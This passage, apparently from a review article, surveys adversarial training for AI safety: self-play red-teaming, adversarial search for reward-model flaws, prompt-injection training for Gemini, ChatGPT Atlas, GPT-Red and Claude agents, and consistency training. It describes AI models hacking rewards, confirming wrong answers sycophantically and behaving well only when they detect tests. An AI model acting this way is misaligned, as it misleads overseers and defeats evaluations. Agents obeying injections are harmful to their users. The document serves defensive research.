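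It is unclear how much of the benefit came from using an attacker that adapts. Liu and colleagues' description of the data suggests that the fixed set contained only plain requests, whereas the self-play defender also trained on disguised ones. Self-play also used 50% more training examples. Training a defender on a fixed set of the self-play attacker's rewrites would have separated the effect of disguised requests from the effect of an adapting attacker.

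Liu and colleagues report times for two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The extra examples made self-play about 44–48% slower on these models. With the auxiliary data, the difference disappeared for Llama and fell to about 15% for Qwen.

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained models against attack programs that adjust to a model's replies. Training Qwen2.5-14B reduced the success rates of two programs that attack with a single message, from 21.8% to 10.8% for one and from 17.0% to 10.5% for the other. A third program, which attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%, a difference of five of the 50 harmful behaviours tested. Self-RedTeam trained the defender on single exchanges, which may be why it helped less against longer conversations. None of these tests included the model trained on fixed requests.

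The defender might also have learned to score well with WildGuard without becoming safer. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. This model generally did better than the one trained with WildGuard, even on the tests that WildGuard scored. The three attack programs used neither of these judges. These results suggest that the defender didn't merely exploit one judge's quirks, but they can't rule out mistakes that all the judges share.

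### Searching for the judge's mistakes

A developer can also search for failures in the reward model that many language models learn from. The reward model gives each reply a score that predicts how much people would like it. If it relies on a shortcut, the language model may learn to exploit that shortcut, which is called reward hacking.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for such shortcuts by comparing two reward models. They train an attacker to write replies that the target reward model scores highly and a second one scores very low. If *R*₁ is the target's score and *R*₂ the second model's, the attacker's reward is

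*R*₁ − *λR*₂

provided that *R*₁ is above the average for ordinary replies to the same prompt. Otherwise, the attacker receives a penalty. The researchers set *λ* between 8 and 12. If *λ* is 10, a reply scored at 1 and −2 earns 21, whereas one that both models score at 1 earns −9. The attacker therefore looks for disagreement, not just high scores.

Nobody labels the resulting replies by hand. The researchers keep only those on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, and pair each with an ordinary reply that the target scored above average. They label the ordinary reply as better. The loss on such a pair is

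log(1 + e^(*R*₁(worse) − *R*₁(better)))

The loss is 2.13 if the target scores the adversarial reply 2 points higher than the ordinary one, and it falls to 0.13 if training reverses the gap.

This labelling method depends on how extreme the disagreement is. In a simulation that treated a larger reward model's scores as the true quality of each reply, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality for ordinary replies (−0.05) but strongly negatively correlated for the attacker's (−0.70). In tests on three leading real reward models, human judges agreed that the attacker's reply was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. The reward models' mistakes were often crude, such as giving a high score to text without punctuation.

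A language model would have checked the labels less reliably than people did, rejecting many correct ones. For the reward model where people confirmed 83% of the attacks, Llama 405B, a large general-purpose model, confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the same replies may fool such judges. Reliable checking also mattered in Python self-play, which collapsed without verified answers.

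Researchers added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Training language models with the resulting reward models could continue for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in. In the simulation, peak quality during training improved only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

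Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar. The method also misses any reply that both reward models wrongly score highly, just as two copies of a Go program can misjudge the same ring of stones. If an attack stops working after two rounds, the reward model may therefore still have mistakes that the search can't find.

### Agents that read hostile text

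AI companies now train agents on generated attacks too. An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across a prompt injection, an instruction that someone has hidden in the text to take control of the agent. The agent should ignore that instruction and finish the user's task.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google built training data for Gemini 2.5. Google generated varied conversations in which an agent used tools, then inserted injections that had succeeded in automated attacks. To obtain correct replies, it explicitly warned the model about injections and kept only the replies that a separate classifier judged to have ignored the injection and completed the user's task. Google then trained Gemini on these replies without the warning, and also used reinforcement learning.

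On 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% against that model to 18% against Gemini 2.5. But the most effective new attack designed for Gemini 2.5 succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email task, down from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0, and 94.6% of the time in a calendar task, down from 100%. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so part of the defence the model learned may be specific to the tools it was trained on.

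But the success rate of an attack that searched through random strings of text fell from 98.6% to zero on the same unfamiliar calendar task. The two Gemini models also differed in more than their safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that training. It does show that testing with old attacks can be misleading, and the researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without new ones.

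OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in the company's web browser. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before submitting it. OpenAI searches for attacks continuously and trains the agent on those that currently defeat it. The company gives no success rates and considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

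OpenAI's later system, GPT-Red, trains an attacker together with several different language models as defenders. OpenAI announced it on 15 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red* (2026). The attacker is rewarded for causing a valid failure. The defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks, The Hacker News (2026) reports. Requiring them to complete their tasks serves the same purpose as the harmless requests in Self-RedTeam, because an agent that stopped work at the first suspicious sentence would receive no reward. Using several defenders also avoids training the attacker on the weaknesses of just one model.

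OpenAI's attack model GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, while human attackers did so in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol. This use is the clearest sign that self-play has moved from research into the training of widely used models. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. However, the two models probably differed in other ways, and OpenAI's comparison doesn't include a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained on a fixed set of attacks.

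Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 by reinforcement learning on prompt injections placed in simulated web pages. An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment had a success rate of 8.0% against the model alone, compared with 13.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Improved safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that scan incoming text, reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 to 1.4%.

An agent can be exposed to a persistent attacker even if each attempt has a low success rate. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article in The Decoder, reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The slower rise suggests that the model was much more vulnerable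 in some scenarios than in others, which an average doesn't show.

Results have improved since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with protective software on. With it off, the success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Zero successes is a strong result, but if the true rate were 2%, 129 independent scenarios would still produce none about 7% of the time.

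### Behaving well, or behaving well when tested

Generated examples can introduce new correlations between features. Suppose that all the simulated emails and web pages used in training contain some sign of being artificial, such as an invented company or an oddly convenient chance to misbehave. A model that behaves well only when a situation looks like a test would then earn the same reward throughout training as a model that always behaves well. A safety evaluation with the same signs could not distinguish them either. Telling them apart would require a situation that the model takes for real use.

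In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Evaluations also appeared largely distinguishable from real use in the model's internal representations. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but it considers the trend worth watching closely. A model that can recognise tests does not necessarily rely on that ability, and Anthropic did not attribute the ability to adversarial training.

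In principle, an adversarial generator could find the distinguishing examples. If a model behaved badly whenever a situation looked real, an attacker rewarded for failures would learn to write more realistic situations. Even if only one generated situation in a thousand passed for real, the attacker could concentrate on that kind, as the maze generators did with rare levels. But an attacker that can rewrite only an email cannot change the rest of the simulation. If the simulated tools respond in a way that reveals the simulation, rewriting the email will not hide it. The deceptive model in Barnes's taxonomy would be even harder to expose, because it would be looking for such signs.

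Another possible remedy is to train a model to behave the same way in situations that differ only superficially. This is a form of consistency training, which uses a model's own outputs as training targets and so needs few or no human labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

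Some models learned to confirm wrong answers because two features always occurred together in their training examples. Users proposed answers to arithmetic problems, and the answers were always right, so "confirm a correct answer" and "confirm whatever the user says" fitted the examples equally well. Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of runs. It reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that develops after training on a narrow kind of bad example) in 72%. For models that had learned a shortcut in restaurant reviews, it helped in half of the runs, no better than chance.

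Two of the methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with an added cue that tends to trigger the fault. They train the model to respond to the second prompt as it would to the first. This works if the response to the plain prompt is good. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models were often sycophantic in response to the plain prompt too, so training spread the fault. One of these methods increased sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average, although it reduced reward hacking by 55.2 points.

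Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable habits and weakens erratic ones. In their experiments, sycophantic replies mostly followed the same template, whereas reward hacking took many forms. Consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning, but had almost no average effect on the instruction-tuned versions.

These findings apply to test recognition only by inference. A model that behaves well only in tests could behave very consistently across them, so comparing two artificial situations would not correct the fault. Pairing an artificial situation with a real one might help if training carried the good behaviour into real use, but could do harm if it carried the bad behaviour into tests. Africa and Mani did not test models that scheme or pretend to be aligned, but they expect such behaviour to be coherent and goal-directed,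 which on their account is the kind that consistency training is most likely to strengthen.
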